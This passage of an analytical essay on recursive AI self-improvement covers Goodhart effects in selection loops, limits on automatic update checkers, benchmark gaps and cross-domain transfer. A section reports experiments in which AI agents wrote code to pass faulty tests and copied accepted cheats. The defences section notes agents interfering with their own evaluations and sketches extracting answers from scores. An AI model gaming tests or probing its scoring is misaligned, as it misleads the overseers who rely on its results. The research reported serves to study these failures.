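Here the fraction is 1/5, so the winner's expected true gain is about 1.4, and the other four fifths of its score is error. Smith and Winkler (2006) made the general point in *The optimizer's curse* that an option chosen for its high estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

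The loop has still made progress. The top scorer is the best available choice, and its gain of 1.4 is much better than the zero expected from a random proposal. A perfect measure would have found a gain of about 3.2. The loop therefore lost more than half of the available improvement because of errors in the score, which also make its progress look five times as large as it is.

Better measurement helps more here than extra proposals. Measuring each proposal four times and averaging the results would reduce the standard deviation of the error to 1 and raise the winner's expected true gain to 2.3. Using the same number of measurements to try 4,000 proposals once each would raise the gain only to 1.6.

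The top scorer may no longer be the best choice if some scores are noisier than others. Neyman's example is a set of medical trials, half of them much less precise than the rest. In a self-improvement loop, the top scorer among 1,000 proposals measured with an error of 1 would score about 4.6 and have a true gain of 2.3. The top scorer among another 1,000 measured with an error of 3 would score about 10.2 but have a true gain of only 1.0. A loop that ranked both groups together would choose the second proposal, even though the first is better. A lab could make this mistake by ranking precisely timed programs alongside essays graded by a model.

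A lucky score can also block later progress. Suppose the current winner has a true gain of 1.5, but the loop recorded its score as 7.2. A new proposal with a true gain of 3 would need at least 4.2 points of luck to replace it, so the loop would reject it about 98% of the time. Measuring the winner again would mostly fix this.

### When searching harder makes the result worse

Errors that follow a bell curve are relatively harmless because very large ones are rare. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, point out that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A very high score therefore most likely combines a fairly large true gain with a fairly large error. When errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme ones are much more common, a very high score may be almost entirely error.

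Software bugs can produce errors like this. Suppose a timer is exact except for a bug that one proposal in 500 triggers by accident, and every proposal that triggers it scores 100. If the loop tries ten proposals, there is a 2% chance that at least one triggers the bug, and the winner's expected true gain is about 1.5. If it tries 1,000, the chance rises to 86% and the expected true gain falls to about 0.4.

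El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation becomes useless and "strong" when it becomes harmful. In one of their models, the true goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, which has heavy tails. As selection gets stricter, the expected true result first rises, then falls back to its value without selection. They estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for a broader class of heavy-tailed errors.

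These results assume that errors are unrelated to true gains. A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that this is implausible for the cases people worry about most, such as a proposal that manipulates its judge. If the programs that trigger the bug in the timer example do so by skipping part of the work, and each has a true gain of −1, then the search through 1,000 proposals has an expected true gain of about −0.4, worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors depend on the goal, the harm can be unlimited. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which maximising the score minimises the goal.

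Scoring some proposals more accurately can make the final choice worse. Thomas and Kwa consider true gains with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2, as in the first example, but remove the errors from all proposals with true gains above 1 or below −1. In a large search, the winner will then nearly always be an ordinary proposal with a large positive error, because the excellent proposals no longer have errors that could raise their scores.

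*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimisation is still useful if the true gains have heavier tails than the errors. AI research may be partly like this, since a few ideas, such as the transformer, have been far more valuable than most others. But a lab can't estimate the tail of its errors from ordinary results, because the errors that matter most come from flaws it hasn't found yet.

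### What no automatic checker can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checker can be free of mistakes for programs in general, so a lab can't use a perfect checker to avoid the problem in every case.

They treat the current agent as a program and a proposed update as another program. A "gate" reads both and always stops with a decision to accept or reject. The true score can be almost anything that depends only on a program's behaviour. In the main proof it is very simple: a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. A perfect gate would accept every update that raises the score and reject all others. The proof shows how to defeat any gate:

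1. Start with an agent that outputs 0, so its true score is 0.
2. Write an update that runs a copy of the gate on the update itself. A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. Make the update output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.
4. If the gate accepts, the update scores 0 and the gate has accepted a false improvement. If the gate rejects, the update scores 1 and the gate has rejected a real one.

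Several obvious workarounds also fail. Moser and colleagues show that no program can reliably find a real improvement even in a list of proposals that contains one. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, because an ordinary program could check every possible sequence of coin flips and make the more likely decision. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write an update that defeats it, but such an update still exists. Giving up one half of the guarantee does work. The Gödel machine requires a proof for each update, so it never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones.

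Time limits can also restore a guarantee. If the score counts only what a program does in its first *T* steps, and the number of proposals is fixed, the gate can run every proposal and compare the results. The trick update then fails because it has to run the gate, which takes more than *T* steps, so it runs out of time before it can answer.

However, this guarantee applies only to the time-limited score. Take an agent that solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test. Each update makes it fast at one task but causes it to fail another.

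| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update raises the test score, so the gate accepts it, but it also makes the agent worse at the tasks themselves. No program in the series refers to the gate or contains code to fool it. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

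The impossibility theorem has limited practical force for labs because they don't need a gate that is right about every possible program. A gate that was right about 99% of the updates a lab's agents actually propose would serve it very well, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a gate. Even the version for random gates, which tolerates errors, requires the gate to be right at least two thirds of the time on *every* update, including one written to defeat it. Moser and colleagues themselves say the theorems don't imply that self-improvement is impossible.

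The theorem also doesn't support the claim that general intelligence is especially hard to score. Its proof scores only whether a program outputs 1, which is about as narrow as a score can be. If the theorem ruled out self-improvement without a perfect score for general capability, it would also rule out self-improvement on narrow tasks, but loops already improve kernels and training code. The example with the time limit is more relevant to labs, because they use short tests to judge systems that will do long tasks. It proves that this kind of decline is possible, but not that it is common.

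### Finding solutions faster and accepting new ones

A score can misrepresent progress even if the checker is always right. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes between finding acceptable solutions more easily and widening the range of tasks for which the system could accept at least one solution.

Lu demonstrates the difference with small logic programs. In the larger version, a program takes eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in pairs, like the rounds of a knockout tournament, until one output is left. Each of the seven junctions uses AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). The agent has to match a target program by changing only the junctions it is allowed to change. It can match 3⁷ = 2,187 targets if it can change all seven junctions, but only 3⁴ = 81 if it can change just the four in the first round.

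One search method tried the permitted programs in a fixed order. When the verifier returned an input on which a program gave the wrong answer, the other method skipped every later program that would make the same mistake. Lu compared the methods in 36,864 paired runs. With all seven junctions open, the first method called the verifier an average of 1,094 times and the second 10.42 times, but both solved the same 2,187 targets.

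The better method never needed more than 35 calls, so a benchmark that allowed 35 calls would have given it 100% and the other method about 1.6%, although both could reach the same targets. Changing the agent's permissions, however, changed which targets it could reach. For example, one target is true if the first four inputs are all true or the last four are. No search method can match it while the final junction has to be AND, but it becomes easy to match once the agent may change that junction to OR.

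Lu's experiment used no neural network. The better method made fewer verifier calls, but it didn't reduce computing by the same proportion because it also had to filter the programs. Still, a lab that could find its next training improvement in ten experiments instead of a thousand would progress much faster. But if all the lab's verifiers are for code and mathematics, a steep rise in its scores may mean only that its agents find acceptable code and proofs sooner.

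Lu also treats choosing a successor as a separate problem with its own requirements. One way to meet them is to test the old and new systems on the same fresh tasks and account for how those tasks differ from the work the system will do after release.

### How much noise training can tolerate

Training makes many small changes to a model instead of choosing one winner, so noise affects it differently. Chojecki derives a condition, the "variance inequality", under which a noisy training step should improve the model on average:

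*ρ* > (*ηL*/2) · (*ρ*² + 1/SNR_G + 1/SNR_V)

Here *ρ* is how well the verifier's scores match the true ones, *η* is the step size, and *L* limits how quickly the best direction can change as the model changes. SNR_G and SNR_V are the signal-to-noise ratios of the model's attempts and the verifier's scores.

For example, if *ρ* = 0.8, *ηL* = 0.5 and both ratios are 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.16 and the condition fails. Raising the verifier's ratio to 10 reduces the right-hand side to 0.69, and the condition holds. Chojecki therefore advises developers whose training has stalled to strengthen the verifier. Chojecki also argues that models that judge their own answers tend to stall because their judgments are about as noisy as their attempts.

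Under the same formula, taking smaller steps is another remedy. With the weak verifier and steps half as large, the right-hand side is 0.58, which also meets the condition. Under these assumptions, a verifier that is right slightly more often than chance could still support progress if the lab could take a great many sufficiently small steps.

The important assumption is that the verifier has no significant bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over many small steps, but a systematic error pushes the model the same way every time. If a verifier always gives extra credit for long answers, the model will still learn to write long answers with smaller steps, only more slowly. The inequality is a sufficient condition, so training that fails to meet it might still work.

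### Code that passes the tests

An AI can score well on a benchmark without producing what people want. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. About half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to accept, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

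METR made that adjustment by having the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR counted an AI approval rate of 34%, for example, as 50%. After the adjustment, the models still scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by automatic tests. Some rejected changes were only badly written, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code.

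This shows that the tests are an imperfect measure. It is weaker evidence of Goodhart's law, which predicts that the gap should widen as developers optimise for the tests. METR found that models improved by both measures, but that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of widening.

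The study also gave each model only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Tests can also reject valid fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen when a programmer wrote the tests to check one particular change.

### Cheating that spreads

The statistical models treat each proposal's error separately, but agents that share their work can copy one another's errors. Vaid (2026) studied this copying in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent was counted once for each round it worked. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Their instructions told them not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't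 complete a task.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that were also told the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing in the shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can apparently still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents with no labels in the record, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

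The behaviour sometimes carried over to new problems. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

These results matter for a lab that runs thousands of agents on one codebase. If one agent in a thousand finds a flaw in a verifier, the lab might expect to lose one result in a thousand, but it could lose far more if the other agents can read that result. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every problem had a faulty test that made honest success impossible, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases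 where it could see an accepted cheat. So the spread of cheats is a serious risk with some models, but not an inevitable result of letting agents share work.

### What the defences can do

The simplest defence is a held-out test on tasks the loop never used for choosing. If the lab retests the winner from the first example, it should expect a score of about 1.4 instead of 7.2. The retest doesn't improve the winner, but it gives the lab a more accurate estimate. Some developers skip this step. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a system called HarnessX, whose developers reported an average gain of 14.5% from improving agents' harnesses but measured it on the same tasks they had used to make the improvements.

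A held-out test corrects for scores that were high by luck, but it misses any flaw it shares with the first test. If one engineer writes both sets of tests and forgets the same case each time, a program that fails only in that case will pass both. The second test needs to measure success in a different way, as METR's maintainers did. Lu similarly points out that repeated checks reduce error only if they are independent, which copies of the same judging model are not.

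A lab also has to keep the score out of the system's reach, because agents have interfered with their own evaluations. It can run the scoring code on a separate computer and give agents no way to change it, but agents can still work out answers from the scores they receive. A system that receives only its total score on 100 yes-or-no questions can find every answer in about 100 more submissions, by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total goes up. The lab can slow this down by reporting scores rarely or rounding them, but its agents will also learn less from honest attempts that fail.

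Fresh tasks solve that problem because answers to old questions don't help with new ones. They take much less work to produce when a program can generate them than when people have to write and check them, so this defence is strongest in the areas that already have the best verifiers. Agents that write verifiers, as in *Veritas*, could reduce the work in other areas if they became accurate enough.

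In one of Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, a warning from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% still cheated if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before the system labels anything as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

A lab can also optimise less. In the timer example, ten proposals gave a better result than 1,000. A lab can use a doubtful score only to discard the worst half of the proposals, then use a slower, better score to choose among the rest, so that the doubtful score's mistakes have less effect on the final choice. This takes longer, however, and speed is the main advantage of an automated loop.

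### Whether human research has the same problem

Human researchers have never had a perfect measure either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that nobody can define a good scientist exactly, so institutions count citations instead. Science still advances, and AI researchers have made great progress with benchmarks that turned out to contain many mistakes.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an imperfect score makes self-improvement impossible. The arithmetic also supports it. If a loop reports a gain of 7.2 when the true gain is 1.4, the score overstates the improvement, but the system is still better than before. The loop can then start again from that better system.

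The comparison is less reassuring about what happens when a benchmark stops tracking what researchers care about. Researchers notice the problem, argue about it and build another benchmark, which they can do partly because they optimise slowly. Suppose a benchmark stays useful until 10,000 ideas have been tested against it. A hundred researchers who each test one idea a week would use it up in about two years, which is long enough to design a replacement. A thousand agents that each test ten ideas a day would use it up in a day.

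An automated lab would therefore have to repair its measures much faster than people do now. It could do part of this automatically, by generating new tasks and comparing independent verifiers. But when two verifiers disagree about which model is better, the lab still has to find out which one is wrong. It can do this case by case, with a longer test or a real trial, but if that takes people, the self-improvement loop has to wait for them or let some errors through.

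## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to others

If training on mathematics and code also made models good at law, medicine and management, a lab wouldn't need verifiers for those fields. The main factual disagreement about self-improvement with narrow scores is how far this happens.

Reed expects models to stay good mainly at what they practise, so other abilities would lag even after years of training on checkable tasks. Greenblatt expects skill at small research tasks to carry over fairly well to full-scale research. Forethought puts more weight on better learning algorithms, which could let models learn new jobs quickly even if trained skills don't carry over. None of the three predicts zero transfer, so an experiment that finds a little wouldn't settle the disagreement. A more useful experiment would measure how much skill carries over and whether that amount keeps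 growing as the narrow training continues.

One way to measure transfer is to compare training on other tasks with training on the task itself:

transfer share = gain from training on other tasks / gain from training on the task itself

Suppose a model scores 50 on legal questions. Training on mathematics raises its score to 53, while training on legal questions would have raised it to 60. The transfer share is 3 of the 10 points, or 30%. That could be enough for a lab that can run ten times as much mathematics training, provided the extra training keeps raising the legal score past 53.

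### Training on mathematics and testing other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. Some copies learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Another learned from a reward for each correct final answer (reinforcement learning).

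The reinforcement-learning copy's mathematics score rose from 28 to 54. Its average rose from 30 to 51 on tests of science, coding, planning and medicine, and from 46 to 53 on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. A copy that imitated long chains of reasoning did nearly as well at mathematics, but its average on the tasks that need little reasoning fell from 46 to 21.

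About two thirds of the gain from 30 to 51 comes from the planning test. The base model scored 10.7 on it, and every trained copy, including those that learned by imitation, scored at least 65. Part of that increase may come from learning the expected answer format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a base model that scored 13% on a mathematics test largely because it ignored the answer template.

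*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less transfer. It tested 18 open models on 16 benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. However, eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on, so they had no new skill to carry over.

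In a more controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, code, or questions that depend on knowledge. No copy improved significantly overall on problems outside its own area. The mathematics copy got better at code but worse at knowledge questions, which included law, finance and medicine. With further training, the gap between trained and untrained areas widened and then levelled off.

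In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. Training on mathematics raised the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 58.5 to 82.9, although the training included almost no programming. It also raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a judging model compares answers to open-ended requests, from 4.3 to 29.9. A copy trained on open-ended conversations, with another model grading its answers, reached 61.2 on AlpacaEval. Training on mathematics therefore produced 45% of the gain from training on conversations, or 71% on Arena-Hard, a similar test.

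Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. This is evidence that more data can't make up for a narrow reward signal, though it comes from small models and a test of which conversational responses a judge prefers.

Transfer in the other direction was nearly complete. Conversation training raised the score on a mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.2, and mathematics training raised it to 79.8, so conversation training produced 93% of the gain that mathematics training did. Both kinds of training therefore probably draw out mathematical ability that the model acquired in pretraining, rather than teaching it much new mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and code.

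This could also explain why the studies disagree. Huan and Yin used base models with a lot of untapped ability, while Hu's small model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. If so, the first round of training will show more transfer than later rounds, but a self-improvement loop depends on the later rounds too.

Whether training on one subject helps or hurts performance on another also depends on the subjects. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics training helped in all three other areas tested, but training on database queries made a model about four points worse at mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training raised puzzle scores from 9 to as much as 24 but made coding worse, the opposite of Yin's result for coding. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model trained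 on games improved by 21.8% at algebra, even though it did poorly at the games.

### Work habits that carry over

Agents may also learn general ways of working, such as checking a result before handing it in. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsing. None of the tasks was software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of its attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and it added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

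It is hard to know how much of this came from practice with rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have copied that model's habits. The experiment was also a single training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data.

In a later Surge AI experiment, reported in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning alone to train Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke a protected feature that already worked. An agent that met 3 of 12 requirements would get 0.25, but even one that met all 12 would get zero if it broke a protected feature.

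The model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks, by 5 to 20 points. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build whole systems over many hours, it completed five of 20 projects, up from one, although its training included nothing that long. With only 20 projects, luck could account for much of the difference. The earlier model had often failed narrowly. On one benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the target tests. The researchers conclude that the model mainly learned to finish its work. That skill would be useful in almost any job, but all six benchmarks test computer work that a program can check.

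Other agent studies suggest that the similarity between tasks strongly affects how well skill carries over. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that training on large numbers of coding tasks also improved other agent work, mathematics and general reasoning. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), practice with general tools raised scores on two other agent benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points, but scores on tests without agent work rose only modestly or stayed the same. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that practice at writing short programs did not carry over well to fixing bugs in large codebases. Training can also lower performance on other tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training models in BabyAI, a simulated environment, lowered their score on an online shopping task from 28.6 to 10.3.

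| Experiment | Trained on | Change on trained kind of task | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan, 14 billion parameters | Mathematics | +26 | +21 on other reasoning, +8 on tasks needing little reasoning |
| Hu, 1.5 billion | Mathematics | +3.1 | −1.8 on all other subjects |
| Hu, 3 billion | Mathematics | +6.5 | +1.4 on all other subjects |
| Yin, 4 billion | Mathematics | +8.2 | +24.4 on HumanEval, +25.6 on AlpacaEval |
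| Mehta, 122 billion | Office work | +17.5 | +5.8 and +2.8 on two software benchmarks |

The changes are in percentage points on different tests, so ranking the rows would be a mistake. None of these experiments tested a job such as running a restaurant or negotiating a contract.

### Programming in unfamiliar languages

A programmer who understands sorting can sort a list in a new language after reading its manual. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the same in Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Befunge, where the program runs in different directions across a grid. Six models were given the full rules and some examples, then had to write programs that are easy to write in Python.

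The models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason with extensive reinforcement learning, did best. It succeeded 95% of the time at copying five characters but 1% at sorting five items. Han and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was tied to familiar material. They attributed this to pretraining models on prediction, and proposed using rewards on artificial tasks to teach models to reason from the start.

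*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) found a similar gap in newer models. The best models solved all 80 of its problems in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% of them in any of five unusual languages, even with five rounds of feedback from running the code.

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same problems in four of the languages. This time the agents could edit files, save work for later problems and run code as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, up from at most 11% in any language in March. It often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6.

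The tools let the agents turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. That is a form of transfer, and a customer who needed the program wouldn't care how the agent wrote it. But the drop after the ban suggests that much of the agents' skill still depends on familiar languages. Written advice about the method didn't help weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it, but 64 with a library of working helper code.

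Han and colleagues were right about the models they tested. But their claim that progress would require a new kind of pretraining looks much weaker now, because better agents with better tools have solved harder problems in the same kinds of language.

### From exercises to famous open problems

Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Guillen (2026) reports in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the model showed a solution can "blow up" in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Guillen also notes that Tristan Buckmaster had just announced a similar result, found with Levent Alpöge, for the related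 Euler equations. By December, AI had also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Braverman (2026) discusses in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*.

An open problem has no known proof to memorise, so these models must have gone beyond the problems they trained on. But they did so within one subject, where a proof is either right or wrong. *OMEGA* (2025) studied this kind of progress on a small scale and found that practice on easy problems helped with medium ones, but the benefit levelled off as problems got harder. The best models are now far past that level. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained its model on, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice on easy problems and how much from practice on harder ones.

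These results were a major reason Patel changed his mind in November. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that progress in AI research depends on persistence and on connecting existing ideas, which models already do very well in mathematics. His example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier.

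This is a good argument that skill could carry over from one checkable subject to another, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs whose results can't be scored quickly. Patel doesn't treat it as proof that current models can do such jobs. In his November reply to objections, he called the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work "totally wrong", because models still lack basic learning abilities. His forecast for every field depends on automated researchers finding better ways to learn.

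Whether AI can create new mathematical theories is more disputed. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Ord's point matters more for transfer, because asking good questions is closely related to proving theorems. If AI is much worse at asking questions than at proving theorems, that would suggest that skills don't carry over easily even within mathematics.

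Labs also have no quick reward for a good theory. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. If models get better at proofs but remain poor at developing theories, that would support Reed. Slow verification also makes it hard to know today whether a model has produced an important theory.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, fairly objects to people who said they would change their minds if AI solved a Millennium problem and then asked for something else once it had. But solving a Millennium problem does not test whether skill at proofs carries over to other work.

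### Designing proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed new proteins using reasoning and code, work that specialised biology models usually do. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works.

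The designs passed a physical test, which is good evidence that general models can do valuable work in biology. It is less clear what the models carried over from mathematics or code. Specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% is a result for the whole system, not GPT-6 alone. GPT-6 may also have learned a lot of biology in pretraining or practised similar tasks.

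Researchers could separate these explanations by testing GPT-6 with the same specialised tools before and after its training on mathematics and code. If the success rate rose from 3% to 11%, much of the improvement would have come from practice outside biology. If it was 11% both times, the biology in pretraining and the specialised tools would be a better explanation.

### What people who train models expect

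In September, Patel (2026) asked three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not arrived by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that models might master everything people put into benchmarks and training environments but still struggle with a gap between simulation and reality. Millidge thought this was unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

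John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that this could happen and described a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people but starts to seem dumb after about a month. Its weaknesses, including poor judgment and a limited ability to check itself, then slow the work down. Mehta's agents learned to run more tests, but software comes with ways to test it, while a model that writes a business plan has to judge the plan without them.

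Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, asked how far the current recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He worries that moving past that recipe may take a new idea that current AI can't supply, according to 张's Chinese summary of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?").

According to the same summary, Millidge attributes the success of reinforcement learning to the fact that a reward depends only on whether an attempt succeeded, while imitation requires a model to match every token of an example, including many that don't matter. O'Neill added that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, which protects a model's general abilities but limits how much new knowledge the training can add. This fits Huan's finding that imitation damaged other abilities and reinforcement learning didn't.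 The limit on new knowledge could be a problem for a self-improvement loop that needs models to learn entirely new jobs.

Schulman also saw a cost in creative writing, where models keep returning to the same themes and character names after reinforcement learning.

### Why jaggedness supports both sides

Sharma's experiment with agents gives an example of jaggedness. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, 76.8% and 78.2%, but scored 11.3% and 99.7% in the unfamiliar languages.

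Kimi's results support Reed's view that a high score can reflect practice on a narrow kind of task. GPT-5.4's results support the opposite view, since a lab has little commercial reason to train a model on Brainfuck. Two models can therefore score almost the same on a familiar benchmark such as SWE-bench but differ greatly in how well their skills carry over.

Jaggedness is also hard to interpret because it describes a model at one moment. Suppose a model scores 90 at coding and 40 at negotiation. If its negotiation score was already 40 before it practiced coding, nothing carried over, but if it was 10, a lot did. The final scores are the same either way. Correlations between benchmark scores have the same limitation.

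The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that AI's abilities could stay uneven for a long time even within mathematics. A lab that wants a general researcher would most need to measure whether training a model only in its strong areas also improves its weak ones.

### An experiment that could settle it

A leading lab could test this directly.

1. Start with identical copies of a strong model that has already had reinforcement learning, so that most of the easy early gains are gone.
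2. Train one group of copies only on mathematics, code and games. Train a second group on the target jobs, such as negotiating contracts and running a small shop. Give a control group simple exercises that teach only the answer format and how to use the tools.
3. Train several copies in each group, and repeat the narrow training with four and sixteen times as much computing.
4. Test every copy on new examples of the target jobs. Use real outcomes where possible, and experts who don't know which copy did the work. Keep these results out of all training decisions, including the choice of starting model. In Mehta's office-work experiment, scores on one of the outside benchmarks had influenced that choice.
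5. Record how well each copy does at first and how many real attempts it needs to reach the standard of a competent person.

Suppose the control group scores 42 and the copies trained on the target jobs score 62. If copies trained only on mathematics and code score 45, 49 and 55 as computing increases, the transfer share (the portion of that 20-point gap they close) rises from 15% to 35% and then 65%, which Reed would have a hard time explaining. If they score 45, 46 and 46, the share stops at 20%, and more training on mathematics and code won't replace practice at the jobs themselves.

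Counting the attempts a model needs to learn a new task tests Forethought's argument separately. A new learning algorithm developed on mathematics, code and games might leave a model's first attempts at running a shop no better, yet cut the practice it needs from 1,000 attempts to 50. Reed would then be right that the trained skills don't carry over, and Forethought would be right that the ability to learn does.

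## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

If agents are only taking over the coding, the rest of AI research should take about as long as before, and models should improve only somewhat faster. In 2025 there was little data to check this. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from the Georgetown University technology policy centre CSET, describes some observers who took AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others who saw it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". By the end of 2026 there were several measurements, and some are hard to explain by faster coding alone.

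### Anthropic's code figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines that reach production. Even for production code, 80% is probably too low, because the system that credits lines to Claude misses some, and other software generated some of the rest.

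Counting lines of code gives a thousand lines for an internal dashboard a hundred times the weight of a ten-line change to how a model learns, even if the smaller change is why the next model is better. The count also leaves out who decided that a change was worth making.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Up to a fifth of the recent code is not credited to Claude. A fifth of eight is 1.6, so the amount of such code per engineer has risen by up to 60% since 2024, when nearly all code was in that category. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to be typing more than before, so much of the remaining fifth is probably machine-written too.

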